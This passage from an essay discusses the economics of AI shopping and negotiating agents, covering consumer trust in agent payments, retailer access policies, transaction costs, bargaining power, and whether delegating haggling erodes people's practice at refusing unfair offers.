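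People seem particularly reluctant to let agents handle payment. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that people expect the AI platform to take responsibility when an agent makes a mistake with a purchase. If agents' owners and sellers both took their complaints to the platform, they would have less reason to confront each other.

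### Which shops let agents in

Some shops limit delegation regardless of what their customers want. Retailers disagree about how much access to give outside agents, and Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). eBay forbids agents from placing orders without human review. Meanwhile, Amazon, Target and Walmart are building AI into their own product searches, baskets and checkouts, according to ConsumerAffairs.

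*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) compares a shop's own agent to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. The agent is convenient and well suited to the shop, but customers can't use it elsewhere, and the shop may use it to steer them towards what it wants to sell. An agent that customers bring with them can compare shops and is more likely to put their interests first, but a shop can slow or block it.

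A shop's own agent does not really represent the customer who uses it. If the shop began to vary its prices, it would control both the offer and the software that was supposed to judge that offer for the buyer. The agent's refusal to buy would be a much weaker check on unfair prices than the customer's own refusal.

### The economic case for delegating

People have good reasons to use agents even if norms suffer. Shahidi and colleagues start from *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other party to a deal, comparing offers, haggling, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. Much of the cost is people's time, and software can do that work for the price of some computing.

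AI agents save people time on deals they would have made anyway, and let them make deals that would otherwise have been too much trouble. Few people would ring 20 plumbers about a leaking sink, but an agent could ask all 20 for a quote.

Agents also change who has the stronger bargaining position. Someone in a hurry to finish haggling tends to give way, but an agent can easily wait for months. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of starting to negotiate in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Inexperience also weakens a buyer's position. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade, often from someone who knows the market far better. An agent that drew on millions of earlier deals could give them "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor".

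Delegating bargaining to an AI agent appeals to people who bargain badly, and they may also have the least practice to lose. Someone who hates haggling and always pays the asking price gets little practice refusing unfair offers. A skilled haggler who delegated would lose more practice and gain less money.

But when an agent gets one side a better bargain, the other side often gets a worse one. If an agent knocks $1,000 off the price of a car, the seller loses what the buyer gains. Only the time saved and the extra deals leave the two sides better off in total. Having an agent also did not put people on equal terms in Anthropic's office market, because those with the better model gained money at the expense of those with the weaker one. Shahidi and colleagues think that providers may offer a limited free agent and a more capable paid one. Poor bargainers who could afford only the free version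 might then lose to other people's agents as they once lost to better hagglers. Anthropic's market had no group that haggled in person, so it cannot show whether poor bargainers would still do better overall with a weaker agent than on their own.

Agents can also do harm by making bargaining so easy that sellers receive too many offers. When software made it easy to write job applications, employers received far more of them and had more trouble choosing. Insulting offers could multiply in the same way. A person who offers $20 for a $75 bike has to type the message and risks a rude reply, while an agent can send the same offer to 500 sellers and spare the buyer the effort and embarrassment. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits on such messages. These would discourage some bad offers, but the deterrent would be a platform's rules or charges rather than a seller's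 anger.

### How much bargaining is left to lose

Most everyday shopping involves no bargaining. A supermarket sets a price for tinned tomatoes, and customers either pay it or don't buy them. This is a little like an ultimatum offer made to thousands of people at once, which a customer can refuse by walking out. But the customer loses almost nothing by refusing when there is another shop nearby, and the staff at the till did not set the price. Fixed prices have already removed haggling, so handing the weekly shop to an agent would remove this weak form of practice in refusing offers, along with some contact with staff.

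The share of purchases that agents make is a poor measure of how much haggling practice people lose. Suppose a household buys 600 things a year and haggles over six of them, such as a car, some building work and a second-hand sofa. An agent that made the other 594 purchases, 99 per cent of the total, would replace none of the haggling, while an agent that made only those six would replace all of it.

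Fixed prices also provide a rough test of whether people need to haggle to stay fair. In the 2010 cross-cultural study, offers rose with the share of food that people bought, even though supermarket shopping involves no haggling. This counts against the idea that people must bargain over everyday goods to stay fair. The study also linked markets to lower demands from responders. That is consistent with fixed prices giving people less practice in refusing, but the study has no data on how often people haggled.

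In rich countries, the bargaining that remains is mostly over used goods, cars, rent, repairs and pay. People already leave some bargaining to others, and many sell their homes through an estate agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first in markets like this, where people already pay someone to represent them. An AI that replaced the estate agent would give the seller only slightly less practice at bargaining. One that answered messages about a second-hand sofa would take away more practice, because people usually handle those messages themselves. Muse and Anthropic's office market have automated this kind of sale.

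People who regularly haggle at a market, as some of the Arsi herders do, have much more to lose by delegating. We can't predict from American online shopping figures how quickly people like them would delegate, or how delegating would affect their norms.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that reliable digital identities and reputations would make it worthwhile to negotiate over small purchases. Agents could then bring haggling back to the supermarket. The listed price of tomatoes might become an opening offer that agents would routinely negotiate down, while people shopping without an agent would have to haggle themselves or pay it in full.
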